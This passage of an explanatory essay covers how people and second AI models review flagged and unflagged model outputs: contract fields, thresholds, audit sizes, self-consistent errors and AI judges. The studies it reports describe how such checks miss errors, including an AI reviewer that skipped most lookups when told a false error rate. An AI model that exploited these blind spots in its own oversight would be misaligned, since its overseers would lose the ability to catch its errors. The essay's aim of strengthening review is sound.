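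The limit can be much higher when the reviewer knows little about the subject. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing between two possible answers. One group saw only the model's response, and the other three also saw its uncertainty in different forms. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

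| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers rejected | Checking helps if the model's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 18.0% | 25% |
| One score for the whole response | 43.7% | 23.2% | 35% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 49.4% | 18.4% | 27% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 41.7% | 11.9% | 22% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the ranking of the four displays is uncertain. But all four limits exceed the 17.5% error rate among the flagged contract fields. Reviewers with the first group's record would raise that rate to about 23%. Contract reviewers should do far better, since they have the contract open beside the field.

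The flagged cases may be the ones on which reviewers do worst. A faint scan, for example, lowers the model's confidence and is also hard for a person to read. A company may therefore overestimate how many errors review will correct if it measures reviewers' accuracy on ordinary fields or assumes that its experts are always right.

Small errors are also easier to miss than large ones. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten five-point scales, then showed them an AI's ratings and asked how far they agreed. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's ratings by at least two points. The raters disagreed with these planted errors 44% of the time, and with correct AI ratings 10% of the time. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

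Dong and colleagues add that the raters rarely revised their own scores, even when they had spotted a bad AI rating. A rater who disagrees with the AI has good reason to keep the original score, so this isn't a failure to correct the AI. The ratings were partly subjective, so 44% is probably too low for facts that a reviewer can look up. The effect of error size seems more likely to carry over to such facts, since 60 days is a plausible mistake for a 90-day notice period and 9,000 days is not.

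The errors that remain may be harder to recognize when the model is more accurate. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The researchers then compared seven models, using AI raters instead of people. The more accurate models tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and most of the loss was on the wrong answers. A reviewer success rate measured with an old model may therefore overestimate how well reviewers will do with its replacement.

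Checking can work very well where errors are common and the reviewer knows the facts. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions can be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

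Raising the threshold from 70 to 95 lowers the share of flagged contract fields that are wrong from more than a quarter to 11%, so reviewers confirm many more correct values between errors.

Psychologists call the tendency to overlook rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. When they reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

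Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than readers had missed in the clinic.

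Researchers have since revised the explanation. Some misses may happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as a factor in some circumstances. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

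The broadest evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated two possible causes of missed targets: people might become worse at telling targets from other objects, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people demanded changed by 1.80 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changed by only 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The true change in the evidence demanded may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

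These results come from visual search, so they are only indirect evidence about checking model output. A baggage screener has to search a whole picture, while the contract reviewer checks a field that has already been flagged. Prevalence also differs, since most of the low-prevalence tests had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and few had them in more than 10%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that applied to contracts, a drop from 17.5% wrong to 11% would produce a shift of 0.35 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average effect.

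The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Contract reviewers seldom get this feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people do the opposite and start to count more things as examples of the rare category, so a contract reviewer who rarely sees a clear error might begin to "correct" acceptable values.

Doubling the contract company's checks by raising the threshold from 85 to 95 lowers the final error rate from 2.2% only if reviewer success stays above 64%. The company could instead spend the same hours on having a second person check bands C and D independently. If each reviewer catches 80% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%, and the final error rate is 1.64%. The higher threshold does better than this only if reviewer success stays above 76%. In practice, both reviewers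 will tend to miss the same hard errors, so the second check will catch somewhat fewer errors.

Other remedies have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and working in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known targets did not improve detection over double screening. Planted errors can still help measure how well reviewers catch errors, if they resemble the model's real ones.

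### False flags and wrong drafts

People who receive many false warnings may start ignoring all warnings, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. At a threshold of 85, more than four in five contract flags are false in this sense. Some of the most relevant evidence on flags for model output comes from translation.

In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each language had four groups of three translators. One group worked without highlights, and the other three saw highlights on words that other professionals had changed, words that a trained error detector had flagged, or words on which the translation model was uncertain. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these, but no kind of highlight made them consistently faster.

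Several translators called the highlights distracting because many marked no real mistake. Others said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors. These complaints are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't demonstrate it, because Sarti and colleagues didn't vary the share of false highlights or test whether responses weakened over time. Translators gave little praise even to the highlights based on other professionals' edits, so better accuracy alone might not have satisfied them.

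False flags can also persuade people that something is wrong when it isn't. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when an AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. In the contracts, a nervous new reviewer could do real harm by changing some of the 1,650 flagged fields that are already right.

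A wrong draft can mislead reviewers even more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The early correct suggestions may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Flagged outputs, by contrast, come with a warning, which should make reviewers more careful.

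People sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI instead of a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

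It may help to show reviewers the model's draft only after they have looked for themselves. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks, with no increase in false alarms. Contract reviewers could similarly read the clause and enter a value before seeing the model's. That would give up much of the time saved by starting from a draft, so it makes most sense for fields where an error would have serious consequences. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, also found that a strong warning about the computer's mistakes reduced over-reliance, while a mild statement had no effect.

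### Trust in what carries no mark

In the contract system, nobody checks an unflagged field before release, but later users may wrongly assume somebody has. The same problem arises within a document when a model highlights only the passages it is unsure of. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may reasonably infer that the rest has been checked, and that this is most dangerous for false claims that a model repeats in every sample. This warning is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and the experimental results are more mixed.

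Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading uncertain words raised agreement with the model's answer from 67% to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step didn't raise agreement, but they lowered the estimated chance of a web search from 34% to 25%. Both results show that uncertainty marks can make people less cautious, but the study measured reactions to whole answers, so it doesn't show directly that people trusted the unmarked words more.

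The translation study's published rates also include the share of unmarked text that translators changed. Translators into Dutch who saw highlights edited 6% to 8% of the unmarked characters, while those who saw none edited 11% to 12% of the same text. This difference is consistent with highlights making translators trust unmarked text too much. But translators into Italian showed the opposite pattern, editing 8% to 14% with highlights and 3% to 4% without. With only three translators in each group, personal editing habits could explain either result.

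In medical imaging, a system can be worth using even if people rely on its marks. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers with AI marks missed 18 of 1,550 lesions, compared with 211 in conventional reading. They found no lesion that the AI hadn't marked, but there were at most 18 such lesions to find, so this is weak evidence that they had stopped looking elsewhere. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers performed much better overall with the AI's help but repeated 70% of its misses, some of which may have been hard cases for everyone.

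A sensible precaution is to label unflagged fields in the contract database "not checked" instead of leaving the status blank. *SpanUQ* similarly advises against any display that implies someone has verified the unmarked text.

### How long to keep checking

The writer of a report usually knows when it is finished, but a person checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or when to stop looking. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh makes this point in an article quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*.

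In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo derives the constant escape rate described earlier from a stopping rule. Suppose a share q of drafts contain one error each, and finding an error that is there takes T minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is

**s(V) = 1 − exp(−V ÷ T).**

Repairing an error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes, and an error that escapes costs C minutes later. The expected total is then

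**V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × C].**

Another minute of checking reduces the expected cost of escaped errors by q(C − R)exp(−V ÷ T) ÷ T minutes. A reviewer who wants to minimize the total stops when this saving falls to one minute, which gives

**V = T × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = T ÷ (C − R).**

The share of drafts released with an error is q × exp(−V ÷ T), which equals q₀ whenever q is at least q₀. If q is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, T is 5 minutes, R is 10 and C is 600, so q₀ is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The next table applies the formulas to several error rates.

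| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Reviewer success | Released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. As errors become rarer, reviewers succeed less often even though their attention never lapses, because they sensibly spend less time on each draft. A low success rate at a high threshold may therefore reflect a reasonable choice, and telling reviewers to concentrate harder wouldn't necessarily save the company anything.

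The rule assumes that reviewers know the true error rate. If they underestimate it by a factor of ten, they save about 12 minutes per draft but let through ten times as many errors, and dealing with those errors turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If they overestimate it by a factor of ten, they lose only about 7 minutes.

A company could easily mislead its reviewers in this way. If it tells them that the contract model is 95% accurate, they may expect 5% of the fields in their queue to be wrong, when 17.5% are. Under Lijo's model, they would then let through 3.5 times as many errors as reviewers who knew the actual rate. Reviewers should know the flag precision, preferably for each band.

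Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality in this model. *HoT* (2025) reports that people checked a model's answers in nearly 25% less time when it highlighted the supporting facts. If highlights reduced T from 5 minutes to 3.75, q₀ would fall to 0.64%, and the best checking time at a 10% error rate would drop from 12.3 minutes to 10.3. This would hold only if the highlights helped people find errors faster, not just accept answers faster.

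The exact formulas hold only if the reviewer finds errors at a steady rate and never reaches a point where the search is complete. A contract reviewer checking a single field is finished after finding the right clause and comparing the value, so the constant escape rate may not apply there. It fits long outputs, such as reports, better. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of using all the planned time, the escape rate falls slightly as the error rate rises, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are.

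### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of this theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

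In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed 9 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In the prompt's units, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

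In these tests, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases in which it looked up a line that exposed it, so it hadn't become worse at recognizing errors. All the errors that escaped were in briefs where it hadn't looked up such a line. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs.

Other results fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that checking increases gradually with the stated error rate. The reviewer did check more when it expected more errors, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upward it always made all nine lookups. The experiment also couldn't properly test the constant escape rate, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

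The experiment used one AI model that followed costs written into its prompt, so it doesn't show how people would behave. It applies more directly to companies that use a second model to check the first. They would need to measure the first model's error rate on the outputs they send for checking, and update the prompt when that rate changes.

### Putting repairable errors first

Finding an error doesn't help much if the reviewer can't fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* therefore compares two ways of ordering a review queue. One puts the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other is similar to the earlier ranking by expected saving per minute, but it uses ease of repair instead of reviewer success and assumes every check takes the same time.

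The test set contained 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144, so even a queue containing only wrong answers would leave 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed. The last two columns give shares of all errors.

| Order of the queue | Left unreviewed | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
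| Lowest confidence first | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Most likely wrong first | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Likelihood, repairability and severity | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The last two queues contained almost the same number of errors, about 142 and 144, but reviewers could repair about 43 of the errors in the first and 102 of those in the second. The confidence queue contained 75 errors, about half as many as the queue based on likelihood alone, yet it led to more repairs, about 64. A team that compared these two queues only by capture rate would have chosen the one that led to fewer repairs.

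The combined score also did better when errors were as rare as in the contracts. With 5% of answers wrong, both queues left about 16% of the errors unreviewed, but 63% of the errors remained uncorrected with likelihood alone, compared with 55% with the combined score.

These repairs followed fixed rules, and no human reviewer took part. The researchers planted the errors and decided which types a reviewer could repair. A wrong number counted as repairable if the right one was in the evidence, but a claim that overstated a finding never counted. The researchers also set the repairability scores by hand, and raising the scores' two components by 0.2 erased the advantage, with 88.8% of errors uncorrected against 88.1%. The results therefore illustrate how two queues can differ but don't predict what a company would gain.

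The combined score also left 67% of the severity-weighted harm unreviewed, compared with 55% when the queue used likelihood alone. It gave wrong numbers, which were easy to repair but had the lowest severity rating, priority over wrong conclusions, which had the highest.

The measure also leaves out errors that the reviewer stops but can't repair. A contract reviewer who can't read a notice period on a bad scan can withhold the value and ask the supplier for a clean copy. The field stays empty for a while, but nobody relies on the wrong number. For contracts, the useful success rate counts wrong values that reviewers either correct or withhold. A company can measure this rate for each type of error by having a second person check a sample of reviewed fields, then use the results to decide which fields to review first.

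## Finding the errors that were not flagged

Reviewers learn nothing about the other 8,000 contract fields by checking the flagged ones. At a threshold of 85, perfect reviewers find 350 errors. The base error rate is 3.5% if every unflagged field is right and 83.5% if every one is wrong, so the capture rate could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. The extremes are implausible, but the review can't rule them out. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive such limits for any partly checked set of outputs and note that they aren't confidence intervals. The limits depend on how many outputs nobody has checked, so checking the flagged fields more carefully can't narrow them.

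### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with abnormal scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

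Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with normal scans have the disease, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans have it. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have it. The scan therefore catches only 57% of cases.

This distortion is called *verification bias*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the proportions found among verified patients to unverified patients, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. The bias used to be common even in major medical journals. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from such journals.

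A review queue can make flags look better than they are because it leaves out the errors they missed. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that interprets orthopaedic case notes. In a test with known answers, the system flagged 27.7% of its outputs. About 861 of these were wrong, which implies a flag precision of about 62%. The unflagged outputs contained about 564 more errors, an error rate of 15.6%.

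The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. If contract reviewers open unflagged fields because the values look odd, they will probably find more errors than they would in a random sample. Complaints from database users can't replace a random sample, because users report only the errors they notice.

Even with a random sample, finding a few more or fewer errors can change the corrected figure a lot. In the scan example, the estimated capture rate rises from 57% to 77% if the 40 biopsies find two cases instead of five, and to 100% if they find none. If the contract company audited 200 unflagged fields, it would usually find between one and eight errors, which would put the estimated capture rate anywhere from 90% to 52%, when the true rate is 70%. Reporting the unflagged error rate as well wouldn't add evidence, because the identity that Gulati and Wunder proved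 ties it to the capture rate.

### How many outputs to audit

The size of an audit depends on its purpose. Suppose the company only wants to see whether any unflagged fields are wrong. If u is the unflagged error rate, the chance that n randomly chosen fields are all right is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong field, gives

**n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − u).**

For small error rates, this is roughly 3 ÷ u. At a threshold of 85, u is 1.875% and the company needs 159 fields.

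Finding one error gives little idea of how many others there are. To estimate the rate, the company needs a sample large enough to make the margin of error, 1.96 × √(u(1 − u) ÷ n), acceptably small. If it wants evidence that the rate is below a limit, the sample size depends mostly on how far the true rate is from that limit. The next table gives rough sample sizes for the contracts, treating the batch as a sample of continuing work. An audit that only describes this batch could use a smaller sample.

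| Purpose of the audit | Threshold 70 | Threshold 85 | Threshold 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at least one wrong field (95% chance) | 97 | 159 | 299 |
| Estimate the error rate to within 0.5 points | 4,500 | 2,800 | 1,500 |
| Show that the rate is below 2% | impossible | over 30,000 | about 900 |

The first row rises with the threshold because a stricter threshold leaves fewer errors to find. Raising the threshold from 85 to 95 doubles the company's review load and almost doubles the audit size needed for the same chance of seeing an error. A better model also requires a larger audit. If errors halve in every band and the threshold stays at 85, the audit has to grow from 159 fields to 319.

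The figures in the other two rows fall. A lower rate varies less from sample to sample, so the company can estimate it to within half a point with fewer fields. That margin is larger relative to the rate, though, since half a point is half of a 1% rate but a sixth of a 3% rate. The last row falls because the true rate moves further below the limit. At a threshold of 95, the company needs about 900 fields for an 80% chance of passing the test.

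For the land registers, the size of the audit depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, 19 of the 2,702 passed pages were wrong, so the formula gives an audit of 425 pages. Munim and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.965, which passed 70.2% of pages instead of 52.8%. At that threshold, 1.3% of the passed pages were wrong, so an audit of 229 pages would be enough.

### What a clean audit proves

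If an audit of n fields finds no errors, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. A clean audit of 100 fields is therefore evidence that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged fields are wrong.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, drew a strong conclusion from a much smaller sample. They needed reference answers to test a system that extracts data from clinical-trial protocols. For each item, GPT-5 checked three annotations, one by a human and two by other AI models, against the protocol and gave a final answer with a confidence rating. Experts checked the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also checked 24 others at random and confirmed them all. The researchers estimated that the reference answers were about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation.

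Twenty-four confirmed answers only show that the error rate is below about 11.7%, which is hardly better than the 12.5% the experts found among the 40 least confident answers. If errors were equally common in both groups, all five errors would still fall among those 40 about 9% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that the confidence scores separated good answers from bad ones, and weaker evidence that the rest were nearly perfect. The researchers could have put the error rate below 5% if they had checked 59 of the remaining answers and found no errors.

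### Drawing and checking the sample

Even a large audit can mislead if the auditors know how the writers got their numbers. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a system that recomputes the numbers in AI-written research drafts from the raw data. To test it, the researchers drew a sample of 300 from the 1,192 numbers that the AI writers had added or changed, and did so before looking up any checker's verdict. Two AI auditors then worked from the raw data without seeing how the writers had calculated the numbers. Both auditors judged 13 of the 300 to be wrong, and another 9 were in dispute, so the error rate was between about 4% and 7%.

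An earlier audit was not random, and its auditors could read the recipes. In a blind second audit of the contested items, auditors disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first. A contract auditor should also work blind, without seeing the model's value in advance or knowing whether the model flagged the field.

Reviewers already check every flagged field, so the company only needs to audit the unflagged ones. If it audits 400 of these and adds the results to the review records, its estimate of the base error rate has a standard error of 0.54 percentage points, compared with 1.09 points for a random sample of 400 from all 10,000 fields.

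Choi and colleagues study a more general version of this method, which divides outputs into groups by confidence and draws a random sample from each. To estimate overall accuracy, they multiply each group's share of all outputs by the accuracy found in its sample, then add up the results:

**estimated accuracy = Σ (group's share of all outputs) × (share right in the group's sample).**

The formula doesn't assume that confidence is calibrated, since it uses the scores only to form groups. But the error in the estimate depends on how the company divides the audit among the groups. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The model had answered 80.54% of them correctly. The next table shows the typical error in the estimate with 200 human labels. The figure for simple random sampling comes from the standard formula, √(0.8054 × 0.1946 ÷ 200).

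| How the 200 labels were divided | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equally among the confidence groups | 4.56 |
| Plain random sample, no groups | about 2.8 |
| In proportion to the size of each group | 2.46 |
| Best possible division, using the known answers | 2.41 |

Dividing the labels equally among the confidence groups was much worse than ignoring confidence. Most answers fell into a few groups, so equal division used many labels on groups that barely affected the total. Proportional division improved on a plain random sample only about as much as adding 50 or 60 labels would have.

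For the unflagged contract fields, the choice of sampling method makes almost no difference to the standard error. With 400 labels, it is 0.68 points for a plain random sample, 0.67 if the labels are divided between bands A and B in proportion to their size, and 0.64 if they are divided equally. Equal division does slightly better because band B is a quarter of the unflagged fields but contains most of their errors. The better reason to sample the bands separately is to learn each band's error rate, which the company needs if it is considering moving the threshold.

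### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have audited unreviewed material in this way for years. In a large lawsuit, software ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people may never read the lowest-ranked ones. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* describes the *elusion test*, which takes a random sample of all the documents that the lawyers plan neither to review nor to hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share among all the documents set aside. This corresponds to the error rate among unflagged outputs, if each missed relevant document counts as an error.

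According to ACEDS, a professional organization for this work, the test is increasingly used alongside, or even instead of, methods that sample the whole collection. When relevant documents are rare, a sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough of them. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes support for sampling the discard pile even when lawyers use ordinary keyword searches.

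The elusion rate can be misleading without the overall error rate. An unflagged error rate of 1.9% is a good result if 5% of all outputs are wrong, but if only 2% are wrong, flagging has made almost no difference. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to widely used review software, offers a test that samples only the discard pile and another that samples all documents. It recommends the second to anyone unsure which to use, partly because knowing the overall share of relevant documents helps in interpreting the elusion rate.

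Sampling all documents also catches mistakes by the people who reviewed them. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. The contract company could underestimate its remaining errors in the same way. If its reviewers miss 20% of the errors in the fields they check, a perfect audit of only the unflagged fields would still suggest a final error rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 2.2%.

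The legal precedent doesn't settle what result is good enough. *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* noted in January 2021 that no recognized body had set standards for validating such tools, so the parties still had to argue about what was acceptable.

### Errors that no threshold reaches

A model can be as confident in some of its errors as in its most confident correct answers, so no threshold can send those errors to a reviewer without sending every output. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, counted such errors in a task where a model matches a name in a table to its entry in the Wikidata database. They ran five small models ten times on each of about 2,000 names. The next table shows what would happen if people checked every name for which a model's ten answers differed. The last column is calculated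 from the study's rounded shares.

| Model | Review load | Wrong in the same way all ten times | Unflagged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 6% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 2% | 5% |
| TableLlama | 18% | 3% | 4% |

These are the lowest review loads that catch every error a threshold on this signal could catch. For Gemma 2 9B, one in ten names would still be wrong even if reviewers corrected every flagged error. More runs would catch some of the remaining errors, since a model that gives a different answer 5% of the time still gives the same answer in all ten runs about 60% of the time. More runs wouldn't catch an error the model makes every time.

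Larger models may have more of these errors, as the two Gemma models suggest. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine Qwen and Llama models. The paper calls an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. In the larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. A larger model would therefore make fewer errors overall, but a higher share of them would go unflagged.

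Tan and colleagues then used four models and two question sets to test how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. By definition, a self-consistent error has zero entropy, so a right answer can't have lower entropy. Token probabilities did little better on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

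A probe trained on the same kind of question reached 0.75 to 0.86. The model's activations therefore contained some information about these errors that the answers alone did not. A company with access to the model could train such a probe on the results of its random audits.

### A second model

A second model may be unsure, or give a different answer, where the first is confidently wrong. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations to the probe raised its AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

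Other studies found much more overlap. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

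These figures are closer than they look because they count different cases. The 60% and 87% cover only cases in which more than one model was wrong, on tests where most or all questions offered a few fixed options. The 9.6% also covers the many questions that the second model got right, and it counts a shared error only if the second model repeated it in every sample. Filling in a contract field is more like answering an open question, but a misleading clause could lead both models to the same error, as a tempting wrong option can.

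Suppose a second model reads the 8,000 unflagged contract fields, and the company sends a field to review if the two models disagree. If the second model disagrees with half of the 150 wrong values and 2% of the right ones, reviewers get 232 more fields, 75 of them wrong. The unflagged error rate falls to just under 1%. Raising the threshold to 95 would achieve about the same rate, but with 2,000 more checks. If the second model disagrees with only a fifth of the wrong values, reviewers find 30 errors in 187 extra checks, and the rate falls only to 1.5%. The company needs an audit to find out how many of the wrong values the second model catches, because errors that both models make don't show up as disagreements.

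In a controlled experiment, Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) found a moderate benefit from a second model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Claude found 56 of the errors in a new session, GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 in total (42.7%).

Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the errors in common and both missed another 65. If they had found errors independently, the overlap would have been about 24, so they tended to find, and miss, the same ones. The advantage may also come partly from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the 82 found by one review from each model. Song's comparison used one of the better pairs of runs, and other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors. Fewer than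 a third of the findings from either reviewer matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real mistakes in the originals, but somebody would have to check them all.

### Using an AI judge to estimate the error rate

A second model could also replace some of the people who carry out the audit. It would judge thousands of outputs, and people would label only enough of them to measure how often it is wrong. Let s be the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, α the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and q the share it accepts overall. Choi and colleagues correct for the judge's mistakes with a standard formula:

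**accuracy = (q − α) ÷ (s − α).**

When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to s, the share of correct fields that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 97% of the correct unflagged contract fields and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 95.93% overall, and the formula gives the true accuracy of 98.125%. But if the company estimates from its labels that s is 96% instead of 97%, the estimated error rate falls from 1.9% to 0.1%. At 98%, it rises to 3.6%. To measure s precisely enough, people would have to label about five times as many fields as in a direct audit.

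Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and found that a judge rarely saved human labels. It did so in 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Even the count of six is optimistic, because the calculation ignores the human labels needed to find enough right and wrong examples and treats the judge's work as free. With the cost of computation included, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold of $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair.

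A model judge can help find errors even if it is poor at estimating the error rate. In the contract example, the second model disagreed with half of the wrong values, which gave reviewers a short list with far more errors per field than a random sample. Estimating how many errors remain still requires people to check a random sample.

### Mechanical tests

Some errors are easier to catch with a calculation than with a second review. A human checker found 13 errors in the *PaperAnchor* sample. Recomputing the numbers caught 11 of them, while an AI auditing agent caught 2. The contract company could test whether the end date equals the start date plus the term, or whether a supplier's name appears anywhere in the document. These tests don't depend on the model's confidence, so they can catch errors in band A as easily as in band D.

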